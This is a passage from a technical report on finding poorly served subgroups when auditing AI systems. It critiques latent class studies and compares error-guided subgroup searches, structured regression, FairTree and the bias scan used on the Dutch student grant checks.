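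Splitting the data doesn't help test whether the classes really differ in the attributes that formed them. Clustering will find differences even where there are no groups. If 100 people's scores follow a single bell curve and we divide the people at the average, the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. An ordinary t-test then gives a statistic of about 13, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. The test is wrong here because it assumes that someone defined the groups before seeing the scores.

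In Neufeld and colleagues' simulations, ordinary 90% intervals for the difference between two clusters contained the true value only 37% of the time when there was no real difference, 86% of the time when the difference was medium, and 91% when it was strong. These intervals are therefore least reliable when the groups may not exist. Forming the clusters on half the data doesn't solve this. The analyst has to use the same attributes to assign the other half to clusters, so the assigned groups will automatically differ in those attributes.

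Selective inference calculates how often chance would produce so large a difference among datasets in which the method would have found the same clusters, rather than among all datasets. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) states that, among those datasets, a test at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis of no difference at most 5% of the time. In one of its illustrations, k-means, a common clustering method, divides two true groups into three clusters, a kind of false split that such a test should catch. *Conditional Selective Inference for the Selected Groups in Panel Data* (2025) extends the approach to repeated measurements of the same people or firms, and conditions on the cluster assignments of all of them.

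The guarantee can make the interval too wide to use if a slightly different dataset would have given different clusters, because little information is then left for the test. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that intervals of this kind are infinitely wide on average.

These methods mostly cover k-means and similar clustering of continuous measurements, and they usually assume the measurements are normally distributed. A latent class model fitted to yes/no indicators selects its groups differently, and Neufeld and colleagues say that statisticians generally have to redo the mathematics for each new selection method. An auditor therefore can't use one of these tests unchanged to show that classes A and B are distinct. Audit reports should also leave out ordinary p-values for differences in renting, language or insurance between classes formed from those attributes, since such differences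 would be significant in a large enough sample even if the population had no classes.

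## Published uses of latent classes in fairness research

Only a few fairness researchers have worked with latent classes, and none of them treats the classes as the groups to audit. One team compares ethnic groups by the latent classes their members fall into, and two others use hidden groups to train fairer predictors. Their results still give some idea of how these models behave on real data.

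### Comparing ethnic groups by their classes

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Cross-sectoral Intersecting Discrepancies within Multiple Groups Using Latent Class Analysis*, set out to measure inequality across several services at once, such as health, housing and energy. They last revised the paper in July 2025. They fit a latent class model to people's answers about these services, leaving ethnicity out, and assign each person to a class. Then they calculate what share of each ethnic group falls into each class. If $r_e$ is the list of shares for group $e$, the discrepancy between two groups is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists:

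$$\Delta(e, e') = 1 - \frac{r_e \cdot r_{e'}}{\|r_e\|\,\|r_{e'}\|}$$

Suppose there are two latent classes, A and B. The first ethnic group has 90% of its members in A and 10% in B, and the second has 60% in A and 40% in B. The numerator is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The length of each list is the square root of the sum of its squared shares, which gives 0.906 and 0.721. The discrepancy is therefore 1 − 0.58 / (0.906 × 0.721), or about 0.11. It would be 0 if the groups had the same shares and 1 if they had no class in common.

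The result depends heavily on how the model divides people, even when their answers stay the same. If a refit split class A in half, with each ethnic group's members of A divided evenly between the halves, the discrepancy would rise from 0.11 to 0.17. Splitting class B the same way would lower it to 0.06. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that different settings may give "slightly varying results", and they choose the number of classes by cross-validation, which tests how well each model fits people it was not fitted to. This is a reasonable way to choose one solution, but it doesn't show how much the discrepancies would change with another.

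The measure also responds weakly to small classes. When the shares of two groups belonging to class B differ by ten points, the discrepancy is 0.006 if the shares are 1% and 11%, but 0.020 if they are 45% and 55%. An auditor looking for a small, badly served class would want a measure that responds more strongly to small classes than to large ones.

The comparison here is between ethnic groups, and the latent classes only describe them. A large discrepancy means that two ethnic groups gave different patterns of answers. It can't show that an AI system makes more mistakes on members of some class.

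### Two surveys and a very small Scottish sample

Yuan and colleagues first applied the measure to their own survey of 878 people from seven ethnic minority groups. The survey covered people's worries about using websites and apps to contact their doctor, deal with housing or manage energy. Separate models were fitted for England and Scotland. The Chinese group had the highest average discrepancy from the other groups in both, at 0.22 in England and 0.23 in Scotland. The next highest averages were 0.14 and 0.09, respectively.

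The two separately fitted models agree, which is encouraging, although the survey included only 63 Chinese respondents in England and 39 in Scotland. The researchers suspect that language explains the result, because 30% of the Chinese respondents in England were not proficient in English. But they had already found that from the answers to a single question, so the latent classes mostly confirmed it.

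Their second source was the Evidence for Equality National Survey (EVENS), which covered ethnic and religious minorities in Britain during the coronavirus pandemic. They used its questions on housing, harassment and money, and compared six of the same groups. Among the 4,348 people in England, the largest discrepancy was 0.023, between the Indian and Bangladeshi groups. Among the 253 people in Scotland, it was 0.54, between the African and Caribbean groups. Discrepancies between the Caribbean group and the other four Scottish groups ranged from 0.25 to 0.53.

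Yuan and colleagues say this is likely related to the "unique background" of the Caribbean group. But in England the Caribbean group had the lowest average discrepancy of the six, so its background can't be the whole explanation unless its effect differs in Scotland.

Sample size is a more obvious possible explanation for the discrepancies. The surveys average at most about 42 people per group in Scotland and 725 in England. Even if every group were truly spread evenly across five classes, chance would produce an average discrepancy of about 0.09 between two groups of 42 people, and 0.005 between two groups of 725. The actual discrepancies average 0.10 among the five Scottish groups other than the Caribbean one, and 0.007 among all six English groups. The chance figures depend on the number and sizes of the classes, but it seems quite possible that most of these discrepancies are noise.

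If the Caribbean group had 42 members, its discrepancies are too large to attribute to chance based on that calculation. If it had only ten, the average chance discrepancy would be about 0.19. All five of its discrepancies would depend on the same ten people, so an unusual sample would raise them together. There may be a real difference in Scotland, but a cultural explanation is premature until someone runs a permutation test.

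### The correlation with deprivation

Yuan and colleagues ran a larger test on data from the 2021 census. They had no records of individuals, so they fitted the classes to 31,810 small areas, using data on central heating, general health, bedrooms and household deprivation. They divided the areas into five groups by the share of residents from ethnic minorities and calculated the discrepancy between each pair of groups. They then repeated the calculation using the ten official levels of deprivation from the government's 2019 indices in place of the latent classes.

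The two sets of discrepancies had a correlation of 0.98, with a p-value of about $10^{-17}$, and the researchers took this as evidence that their method is reliable. They calculated the correlation from two tables of 25 numbers each. In each table, five of the numbers are the zeros on the diagonal, where a group is compared with itself, and the other 20 cover each pair of groups twice, so there are only ten distinct pairs.

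Removing the duplicates and zeros hardly changes the correlation, which is still 0.98, but makes the p-value meaningless. Even the ten pairs aren't independent, because they come from only five groups. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, so a permutation test that shuffled them could not give a p-value below 1/120, or about 0.008.

A high correlation was also likely from the start. The five groups form a sequence from few minority residents to many, and living conditions change steadily along it. The number of steps between two groups alone has a correlation of 0.85 with the census discrepancies. Household deprivation was also one of the four inputs to the classes, so some agreement with a deprivation index is built in. The result suggests that the classes capture differences in living conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether they would help find an AI system's errors.

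### Does a discrepancy predict a gap?

Yuan and colleagues tested that separately. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the census data to predict whether an area was deprived, meaning in the five most deprived of the ten official levels. A false positive in their study is a deprived area that the classifier labels as not deprived, which might miss out on public money as a result. They trained on 80% of the areas, tested on the rest and repeated this ten times.

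The table shows their results, together with two columns calculated from the deprivation levels they report for each group.

| Minority share of residents | Areas | Discrepancy from first group | Share of areas that are deprived | Share of deprived areas at level 5, next to the cut-off | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 26,273 | 0 | 44% | 23% | 12.3% |
| 20–40% | 3,592 | 0.50 | 75% | 14% | 7.1% |
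| 40–60% | 1,229 | 0.68 | 83% | 11% | 4.2% |
| 60–80% | 591 | 0.86 | 91% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 80–100% | 125 | 0.93 | 97% | 2% | 0.0% |

The two groups with the largest discrepancy also have the largest gap, 12.3 points. The paper swaps their false positive rates in one sentence, but according to both the table and the conclusion, the classifier more often missed deprived areas with few minority residents.

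The researchers worried that the zero might be due to a small test sample. The top group has about 121 deprived areas, so each test would include only about 24. But if each repeat used a new random split, the ten tests together would have covered roughly nine in ten of those areas without an error. The error rate is probably very low, even if not exactly zero.

Deprivation is much more common in areas with many minority residents. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor usually has different error rates in groups whose data differ in this way. A gap in error rates alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier learned one group badly.

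Different base rates don't always produce a gap in the false positive rate. If deprived areas had the same distribution of census data in every group, a classifier that did not use ethnicity would miss the same share of them in each group, however common deprivation was. Pfohl and colleagues call this case "label shift". It doesn't fit the census example, because the severity of deprivation among deprived areas differs between groups. In the group with the fewest minority residents, 23% of deprived areas are at level 5, right next to the cut-off, where mistakes are easiest to make, compared with 2% in the group with the most.

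This could account for most of the gap. A classifier that missed 40% of areas at level 5, 10% at level 4 and none at levels 1 to 3, regardless of who lived there, would have false positive rates of about 11%, 8%, 6%, 5% and 1% in the five groups. That is a gap of about ten points, even though the classifier treats equally deprived areas alike. The real rates fall faster than these, so there may be another cause as well.

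Pfohl and colleagues recommend evaluations that control for such differences, for example by reweighting one group to resemble another. The simplest version here would compare areas at the same level of deprivation. If the gap disappeared, the classifier's mistakes would still cost some deprived areas money, but the remedy would be to make it more accurate near the cut-off rather than to look for a problem with one kind of area.

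Yuan and colleagues then repeated the experiment with five groups of equal size, because 83% of the areas had been in the first group. The false positive rate was 13.8% in the group with the fewest minority residents and 6.2% in the group with the most. The three groups in between had rates of 11.3%, 12.8% and 12.3%. The differences between these rates are within the variation between repeats, although the discrepancies between the three groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.31.

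The discrepancy did not reliably predict the size of the gap in false positive rates. The first and fourth groups had a discrepancy of 0.57 and a gap of 1.5 points, while the fourth and fifth had a smaller discrepancy, 0.40, but a gap of 6.1 points. Among the six pairs that leave out the fifth group, the correlation between discrepancy and gap is about zero. A neural network trained on the same data showed a similar pattern. In this experiment, the discrepancy mainly separated the areas with the most minority residents from all the others, although the researchers present it as an early warning of unfairness.

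The researchers didn't check whether the classes stayed the same under resampling. They only recalculated the discrepancies on random samples of 80% and 90% of the areas, which changed the values by less than 0.01. Samples that large overlap a great deal, and similar discrepancies don't prove that the classes kept the same members. The paper also gives two different values for the same pairs of groups in the full census data. For example, the discrepancy between areas with 40–60% and 80–100% minority residents is 0.27 in one table and 0.32 in another. The Scottish survey most needed a resampling check, because its model used data from only 253 people.

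### Hidden groups in training

Other researchers use mixture models to build predictors rather than test them. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ROME, a method for reducing errors in whichever group has the highest error. It is meant for developers who have data on sensitive attributes, such as race and sex, but may not be allowed to use them directly as inputs to the predictor.

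The first version is close to a latent class model. It uses the sensitive attributes to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each hidden group and fits a separate linear regression for each group. It then combines the regressions so that the result remains reliable under an unfavourable mix of groups. Unlike an audit, it uses the outcome to form the groups, because the aim is to find people for whom the same facts predict different results.

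This worked on artificial data with 8,000 people in four known groups, even when the algorithm started with half of them in the wrong group. Over 100 repeats, the average squared error in the worst group fell from 36.6 to 32.6. On real data, the same version sometimes found nearly identical groups and sometimes failed to reach a solution. This is probably the paper's most useful result for an auditor, because the simulated data matched the method's assumptions and the real data apparently did not.

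The second version replaces the regressions with neural networks. Several specialised networks take only the non-sensitive attributes as input. Another network sets the weight given to each of them, using the sensitive attributes or, in one variant, all the attributes. The training objective gives 95% of its weight to the average error and 5% to the error in the worst hidden group. Liu and colleagues tested it on three public American datasets, measuring the error in the worst of several groups defined by recorded attributes.

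| Dataset | Ordinary network without sensitive attributes | Best existing fairness method | Ordinary network with sensitive attributes | Better ROME variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school admissions | 0.830 | 0.827 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Communities and crime | 0.0326 | 0.0298 | 0.0285 | 0.0271 |
| American Community Survey | 0.0053 | 0.0053 | 0.0046 | 0.0047 |

ROME beat the existing fairness methods on all three datasets, but much of the improvement may come simply from having the sensitive attributes. An ordinary network given those attributes achieved about two thirds of ROME's improvement on the law school data and three quarters on the crime data, and it did slightly better than ROME on the survey data. Still, ROME comes close to or beats that network without using the sensitive attributes in its specialised predictors, which is what it was designed to do.

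Liu and colleagues measured these errors in groups other than the hidden ones, and they say that the two sets of groups need not correspond. Their results therefore can't show whether the hidden groups are stable or whether the system serves one of them badly. They also note that developers need the sensitive attributes during training, that the regression version depends on its starting values, and that the neural version is hard to interpret.

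### When nobody recorded the sensitive attribute

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) addresses the case in which developers don't have the sensitive attribute, and treats that attribute as a latent class. For categorical data, the method fits the same kind of model as latent class analysis to attributes that may be related to the sensitive one, such as marital status. It then uses linear regression to remove the part of the predictors that the posterior class probabilities explain, and penalises predictions that still depend on those probabilities.

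Their three datasets do record the attribute, so they could check how well the classes recover it. They measured this with the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher probability of belonging to it than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.70 for gender in American income data, 0.62 for race in data on criminal defendants and 0.57 for gender in heart recordings.

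These modest scores show the danger of naming a latent class after the group you hope to find. For the income data, the model used age, marital status and relationship status. The clearest division in those attributes may well be between older married people and younger single people, which is only loosely related to gender.

To keep the classes identifiable in the defendant data, Lin and Booth reduced race to two categories and left out a text version of a risk score that was already in the data as a number. By their count, the model would otherwise have had too many parameters.

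Training with the penalty reduced the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates from 4.6 points to 2.5 in the income data, and from 24.2 to 13.0 in the defendant data. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.7% in the income data and from 68.1% to 67.8% in the defendant data. The results for a second measure, the difference in average predictions, are harder to compare because Lin and Booth assess their own method with a different measure, based on the estimated groups. The remaining difference in the income data is 5.8 points, compared with 8.9 without the penalty, although they describe it as near zero.

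Lin and Booth warn that they assess fairness relative to an estimated attribute, so errors in the estimate may limit the protection for the real groups. When several attributes could define the hidden groups, their method has an optional step that chooses the grouping with the smallest difference between groups, which would be unsuitable for an audit. They list valid inference after this kind of selection as future work.

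### The missing direct test

As of December 2026, no published audit appears to use latent classes as its groups, compare an AI system's errors between them and report how stable the gaps are. The studies that sound closest use latent classes for other purposes. *Disparities in Medical School Clerkship Grades Associated With Sex, Race, and Ethnicity* used latent class analysis to sort students at Johns Hopkins University into low, middle and high performers, then predicted each student's class and compared the errors between ethnic groups. Zhang and colleagues used latent classes to describe patients' social needs but did not test a classifier on them.

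The 73 healthcare studies reviewed by Mahamadou and colleagues also defined groups by recorded attributes, such as sex, race, handedness and scanner make. The review suggests that latent class audits are rare at best, though it could have missed some because its search required the phrase "bias mitigation" and ended in 2024.

The evidence for latent class audits is therefore indirect, coming from simulations and from studies of health and inequality. Nobody seems to have tested whether the whole procedure finds the people an AI system fails, or how often it reports a gap that doesn't exist.

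Other kinds of audit have had such tests. Roy and colleagues used artificial patients so that they would know which disparities existed. They note that an audit may find nothing because there is no disparity, because the auditor examined the wrong attributes, or because the group was too small, and that the result looks the same in each case. An audit that uses latent classes may also find nothing because the model merged the affected people with others.

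*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of language models in India, examines listed intersections, such as caste with class, for bias beyond what the separate attributes would predict. On artificial data with planted interactions, a common test based on shuffling flagged an average of 66 false subgroups per dataset. A test that first accounted for each attribute's separate effect flagged an average of 0.09 and found 84% of the planted interactions. A comparable experiment for latent classes would give one small class a higher error rate, run the full audit on many simulated samples, and count how often it found that class and how often it wrongly reported a higher error rate for another.

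## Other ways to find poorly served subgroups

Latent class analysis identifies attributes that tend to occur together. If the audited system fails people whose combination of attributes is no more common than expected by chance, the classes won't show the problem, however many people the auditor includes.

Suppose half the people in an audit rent their homes, half speak another language at home, and the two attributes are unrelated. The system errs on 20% of the people who have both attributes or neither, and on nobody else.

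| Error rate | Speaks another language | Doesn't | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Doesn't rent | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Everyone | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Only comparing the intersections reveals the gap. For each attribute on its own, the error rate is 10% in both groups. A latent class audit shows no gap either, because one class is enough to reproduce two unrelated attributes. Forcing the model to use two classes doesn't help, because the classes can differ in only one attribute if the attributes are to remain unrelated. One class might contain more renters, for example, but half of each class would still speak another language, so the error rate would be 10% in both.

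Few real systems are this symmetrical, but unrelated attributes are common. About half the people in most ethnic groups are women, so a latent class model with only gender and ethnicity as indicators would be unlikely to separate Black women from Black men. It would probably have missed the 9.5-point gap between them in the British facial recognition test.

### Estimating error rates for known intersections

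An auditor who can list the intersections that matter doesn't need to discover groups, but many of the listed groups are small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) makes estimates for small groups steadier by borrowing information from related groups.

The auditor first measures the error rate $Z_a$ in each intersection $a$, which contains $n_a$ people. A regression then predicts these rates from a list of features $\phi^a$. The list includes each separate attribute, such as being a woman, and each exact intersection, such as being a Hispanic woman over 80. It can also include other explanations, such as how ill the group's members are. The regression chooses the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

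$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi^a - Z_a\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measure for a single person. The first term keeps the estimates close to the measured rates, especially in large groups, and the second penalises large coefficients. The estimates equal the measured rates when $\lambda$ is zero, and every group gets the same average when $\lambda$ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation.

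Suppose the average error rate is 12%, and it is 1 point higher for women, 3 points higher for Hispanic patients and 6 points higher for patients over 80. If an audit includes six Hispanic women over 80 and the system makes no errors on them, their measured error rate is 0%. The regression would estimate a rate much closer to 22%, because six people are too few to justify a large coefficient of their own.

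The researchers tested structured regression on a system that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true rates, and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Race, age and gender made 32 groups, of which eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. For these small groups, its estimates were far more accurate than the measured rates. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should.

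Two simpler shrinkage methods were almost as accurate, so much of the improvement seems to come from shrinkage itself. The regression's main advantages are that it gives intervals and can test explanations. An auditor can compare a regression that uses only the separate attributes with one that adds their combinations. In the opening example, the first would predict 10% for everyone, while the second would reproduce all four rates. The intersectional effect is 20 − 0 − 0 + 20, or 40 points, and with 2,000 people its standard error would be only about 2.5 points.

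For the diabetes system, race, age and gender helped explain false positive rates even after the researchers allowed for clinical differences. They detected no variation in false negative rates, but they rightly attribute this to small samples and don't conclude that the rates were equal. The published tests didn't include combinations such as race with gender, so they can't show whether any of the gaps were intersectional.

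Structured regression needs recorded attributes and enough people to estimate each attribute's separate effect. It works worst for a small group that the system treats very differently from every related group, because the regression pulls the small group's estimated rate towards the rate predicted from the related groups.

### Searches guided by errors

An auditor who doesn't know which groups to list can search for combinations of attributes with unusually many errors. Michael Kearns and colleagues developed an influential version of this idea in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), which uses an example much like the one that opens this report. They treat the audit as a prediction problem. If a second model can predict the system's errors from people's attributes, the people for whom it predicts errors form a poorly served subgroup.

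They also proved that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, so practical versions use shortcuts, such as the linear regressions in their program, GerryFair. In the opening example, the coefficients for renting and language would both be zero, so the program would find nothing unless the auditor added the combination as an input.

Conditional Bias Scan searches the combinations directly. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) describe it in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*. The auditor names a protected group, such as Black defendants, and a type of error. The method then has three steps:

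1. Use similar people outside the protected group to estimate how likely each member would be to suffer the error if the system treated both groups alike.
2. Search for the subgroup whose errors most exceed these expectations. A subgroup can allow several values of each attribute, such as "men with no prior offences or one".
3. Repeat the search on shuffled data to see how high the best score gets by chance. This corrects for the number of subgroups searched.

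For false positives, let $I_i$ be 1 if the system wrongly flagged person $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat I_i$ be the expected probability. The score of subgroup $S$ is

$$F(S) = \max_{q>1} \sum_{i \in S}\left[I_i \ln q - \ln(1 - \hat I_i + q \hat I_i)\right]$$

where $q$ is the factor by which the subgroup's odds of an error exceed the expected odds. A subgroup of 100 people with 20 errors where 10 were expected scores 4.4. One of 400 people with 60 errors where 40 were expected scores 4.9, although its excess is 5 percentage points instead of 10. The scan therefore returns the subgroup with the strongest statistical evidence, which may not be the one with the largest gap.

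In tests on 100 partly artificial datasets, Boxer and colleagues planted a bias in a random subgroup and measured how well each method recovered its members. Every version of their scan did better than GerryFair. However, the versions that compare error rates also flagged subgroups that had well-calibrated predictions and differed only in the true rate of the outcome. Pfohl and colleagues' warning about unequal base rates therefore applies to this kind of search too.

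The researchers then audited COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among men who did not reoffend, the system had flagged 44% of Black men and 19% of other men as high risk. This 25-point gap is only slightly larger than the already well-known 22-point gap between all Black defendants and everyone else.

The result for age is more informative because it shows a problem hidden by comparing the two age groups as a whole. COMPAS scores were about equally well calibrated for defendants under 25 and for older ones. But among men with up to five prior offences, the older men reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores. The journal version (Boxer and colleagues, 2026) also reports significant intersectional bias in a system trained on German credit data.

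Conditional Bias Scan would find the gap in the opening example, because among people who speak another language the error rate is 20% for renters and 0% for everyone else. Its main weaknesses are that the auditor must choose a protected group and that the result depends on good estimates of the expected errors. It also needs attributes such as age to be divided into ranges beforehand. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, propose a related search that learns the ranges itself. It penalises subgroups in which other characteristics still strongly affect the outcome.

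### FairTree

Debelak (2026) takes a different approach in *FairTree*, which adapts a method for checking whether exam questions are fair. It can use age without dividing it into bands and doesn't require a protected group. The program sorts people by one attribute and adds up how far each prediction error $R$ differs from the average:

$$W(t) = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor nt \rfloor} \left(R_{(i)} - \bar R\right)$$

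If the errors are unrelated to the attribute, this sum stays near zero. Suppose 1,000 people are sorted by age, and the system wrongly flags 25% of the youngest 200 and 10% of the rest, with no false negatives. After the first 200 people, $W$ is about 2.3, above the 5% threshold of 1.36. The program splits the sample there and repeats the test within each part. With several attributes, it corrects for the number of tests and splits on the attribute with the strongest evidence.

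For a yes/no classifier, $R$ is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct answer. If a group has more errors of both kinds, these errors can cancel out. FairTree therefore runs a second test on the squared errors, which detects groups for whom the system makes more errors even if they don't lean in one direction.

Debelak compared this "fluctuation test" with a slower version based on shuffling and with SliceLine, an existing program that searches for groups with high errors. SliceLine found nothing at its default setting, so the table gives its results at a more sensitive setting. All rows except the last show how often each method identified the right attributes.

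| Simulated situation | Fluctuation test | Shuffling test | SliceLine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no attribute matters, out of six | 99% | 18% | 40% |
| Errors affect only boys writing on one topic | 100% | 52% | 49% |
| Large errors affect a 10% minority | 93% | 86% | 5% |
| Gender is correlated with the attribute that matters | 66% | 48% | 38% |
| No real difference, 500 people (false alarms) | 3% | 4% | 26% |

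The fluctuation test did best throughout, but it often missed small groups when the effect was smaller. In another simulation of 500 people, it detected a difference of half a standard deviation of the errors 91% of the time when the affected group had 100 members, but only 32% of the time when it had 50. For a classifier with an error rate of about 12%, that difference would be a gap of roughly 16 percentage points. This conversion is approximate because the simulations used essay scores from 1 to 4, not yes/no answers.

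FairTree can also miss poorly served intersections. It found the boys writing on one topic because their errors raised the average for all boys, which led the program to split by gender. In the opening example, neither attribute changes the average by itself, so the program would normally stop before reaching the intersections. The auditor can avoid this by adding pairs of attributes as extra variables, but this increases the number of tests.

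### Clustering on attributes and clustering on errors

Clustering people by their attributes produces groups of similar people, whether or not the system treats the groups differently. If the clustering also uses errors, the groups are more likely to differ in their error rates, but the auditor then has to measure those rates on people who were not used in the clustering, as with a latent class model that uses errors as an indicator.

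FairVis, an early interactive tool by Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019), first clusters people with similar attributes, then identifies the attributes that best describe each cluster and calculates the cluster's error rates. It lists the clusters with the worst results first, so that the user can examine them and compare them with similar groups. This method is close to a latent class audit and has the same weakness with unrelated attributes. The measured error rate of the top-listed cluster is also biased upwards, as is the largest gap between latent classes.

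Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, offers a tool that groups people using both their attributes and the system's errors. It starts with everyone in one cluster. It then repeatedly picks the cluster in which the chosen measure varies most and splits it in two by attributes, as long as both halves are above a minimum size. According to the OECD's *Unsupervised bias scan tool* page, the measure can be the false negative rate, the false positive rate or accuracy. The tool doesn't need data on ethnicity or other protected attributes, which European privacy law often prevents organisations from collecting.

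### The Dutch student grant checks

The best-documented use of the tool concerns grants for Dutch students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, the government agency DUO used a simple scoring rule to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to have moved out. The rule gave higher scores to students who were younger, lived near their parents or were in vocational education. In 2024, the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

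*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applies the tool to data on 214,599 students from 2014. It forms clusters from the students' education, age and distance from their parents, then uses national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
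|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The third cluster, which is the worst, points towards the group that suffered discrimination, but by these figures it contains only about 35% of the students with a non-European background. The second contains about half. Someone who looked only at the third cluster would have missed most of the affected group.

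The test was also easier than it looks. It measured the share of students labelled high risk, rather than error rates, because the agency knew the true answer for only 3,179 students. DUO's rule calculated that label mainly from the same three attributes that formed the clusters, so large differences between clusters were almost guaranteed. The result is therefore weak evidence that the tool can find a hidden gap in error rates.

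The labels may also have had little influence on the clusters. The published procedure requires that a split leave at least one half with a rate no lower than the original cluster's, which is always true because the original rate is an average of the two. The labels otherwise determine only which cluster to split next, and this order made no difference because the researchers let the procedure run until it had tried every cluster. If the software follows the published procedure, the labels could affect the final clusters only through the researchers' choice of a minimum size.

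That choice affects which students an investigator would look at. The *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by the same foundation, Algorithm Audit, describes an earlier run on the same 214,599 students. Its worst cluster had 27,196 students, of whom 53% were labelled high risk, compared with 35,042 and 50% in the later paper. The earlier cluster contained only students at the higher vocational levels, although the report names attending the lowest levels as one of the attributes most strongly associated with a non-European background. Both runs did find that vocational students living near their parents were at risk.

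The report's main analysis used group statistics on migration background and found more than the clustering did. Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to be labelled high risk, and three times as likely to receive a home visit that found no wrongdoing. The second figure is closer to an error rate than the first. Clustering could not have revealed it, because staff also chose whom to visit.

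Holstege and colleagues improved the tool by testing the clusters on data not used to form them and by correcting for the number of clusters. In their simulations, clusters with identical true rates appeared to differ on the data used to form them, but not on new data. They present the tool as a starting point for human investigation, which seems right.

### What each approach costs

Error-guided searches are better at finding rare combinations. For example, a system audited on 2,000 people might err on 40% of a group of 60 and 10% of everyone else. With six yes/no attributes, an auditor can define 728 groups by requiring some attributes to be present or absent and ignoring the others. After a Bonferroni correction for all 728, a group of 60 would need a gap of about 16 points to be significant, compared with 8 if the auditor had chosen it in advance. The 30-point gap in this example is large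 enough to remain significant after the correction.

If the latent class model merged those 60 people with 600 others, the combined class would have a gap of less than 3 points. Even with only three classes to test, a class of that size would need a gap of more than 3 points, so the audit would probably miss the problem.

Latent classes do better when the system fails people who share a general situation but not an exact set of attributes. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 people belong to a hidden class in which each of six attributes is true of 70%, compared with 20% of everyone else. Modal assignment would put the roughly 179 people with at least four of the attributes in this class, and 83% of them would really belong to it. A search that requires three particular attributes would find an equally pure group of only about 83 people. The margin of error for that group's error rate would be almost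 50% larger, and the auditor would still have to correct for the search.

Latent class analysis can also use data on people for whom the correct answer is unknown, while an error-guided search can't because it requires knowing whether the system was wrong about each person.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on whether the auditor knows which groups matter, how the attributes are related and how many people could have suffered the error. For a false negative rate, only people who are ill count. The numbers below are rough guides based on the required sample sizes given earlier, and detecting a smaller gap would require more people.

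| Situation | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| Known groups with at least 250 relevant people each | Compare the groups directly |
| Known groups, some of them smaller | Structured regression |
| Unknown groups, a few thousand relevant people, and a possible problem with rare combinations | Error-guided search |
| Unknown groups and six or more related attributes | Latent class analysis |
| Unknown groups and fewer than 500 relevant people | A few comparisons chosen in advance |

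With more attributes, a search has to consider many more groups. Six yes/no attributes allow 728 groups, and eight allow 6,560. An auditor with many attributes and a small sample should therefore limit the search to pairs of attributes or use latent classes. An auditor who already knows which groups to check has little reason to use either method before checking them directly.

### Using two methods together

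An auditor can check a latent class audit and an error-guided search against each other by exploring with both on one half of the data and testing the results on the other. In the running example with two classes, the search would, on average, give its highest score to uninsured renters, who are exactly the people modal assignment places in class B. Such agreement shows that the class has a simple description and that the gap doesn't depend on the latent class model alone. It isn't independent confirmation, because both methods used data from the same people.

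Disagreement between the search and the latent classes can be more useful than agreement. If the search finds a group whose members are spread across several classes, the classes were the wrong tool for finding that problem, and the auditor should test the group directly. If a class has a gap but the search finds nothing, the errors may be spread over many combinations, each too small for the search to detect. The auditor can then check whether the class gap reappears in the second half of the data.

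Auditors can also search within each class. In the opening example, the single class has an unremarkable error rate of 10%, but comparing pairs of attributes inside it would reveal the groups with rates of 20% and 0%. If a class has a gap, structured regression can show whether the separate attributes explain it or some combination adds to it.

An auditor could use class B as the protected group in Conditional Bias Scan and compare its members with similar people in class A, but would need to match them on attributes that weren't used to form the classes. Modal assignment puts everyone with the same answers in the same class, so nobody in A has the same indicators as someone in B.
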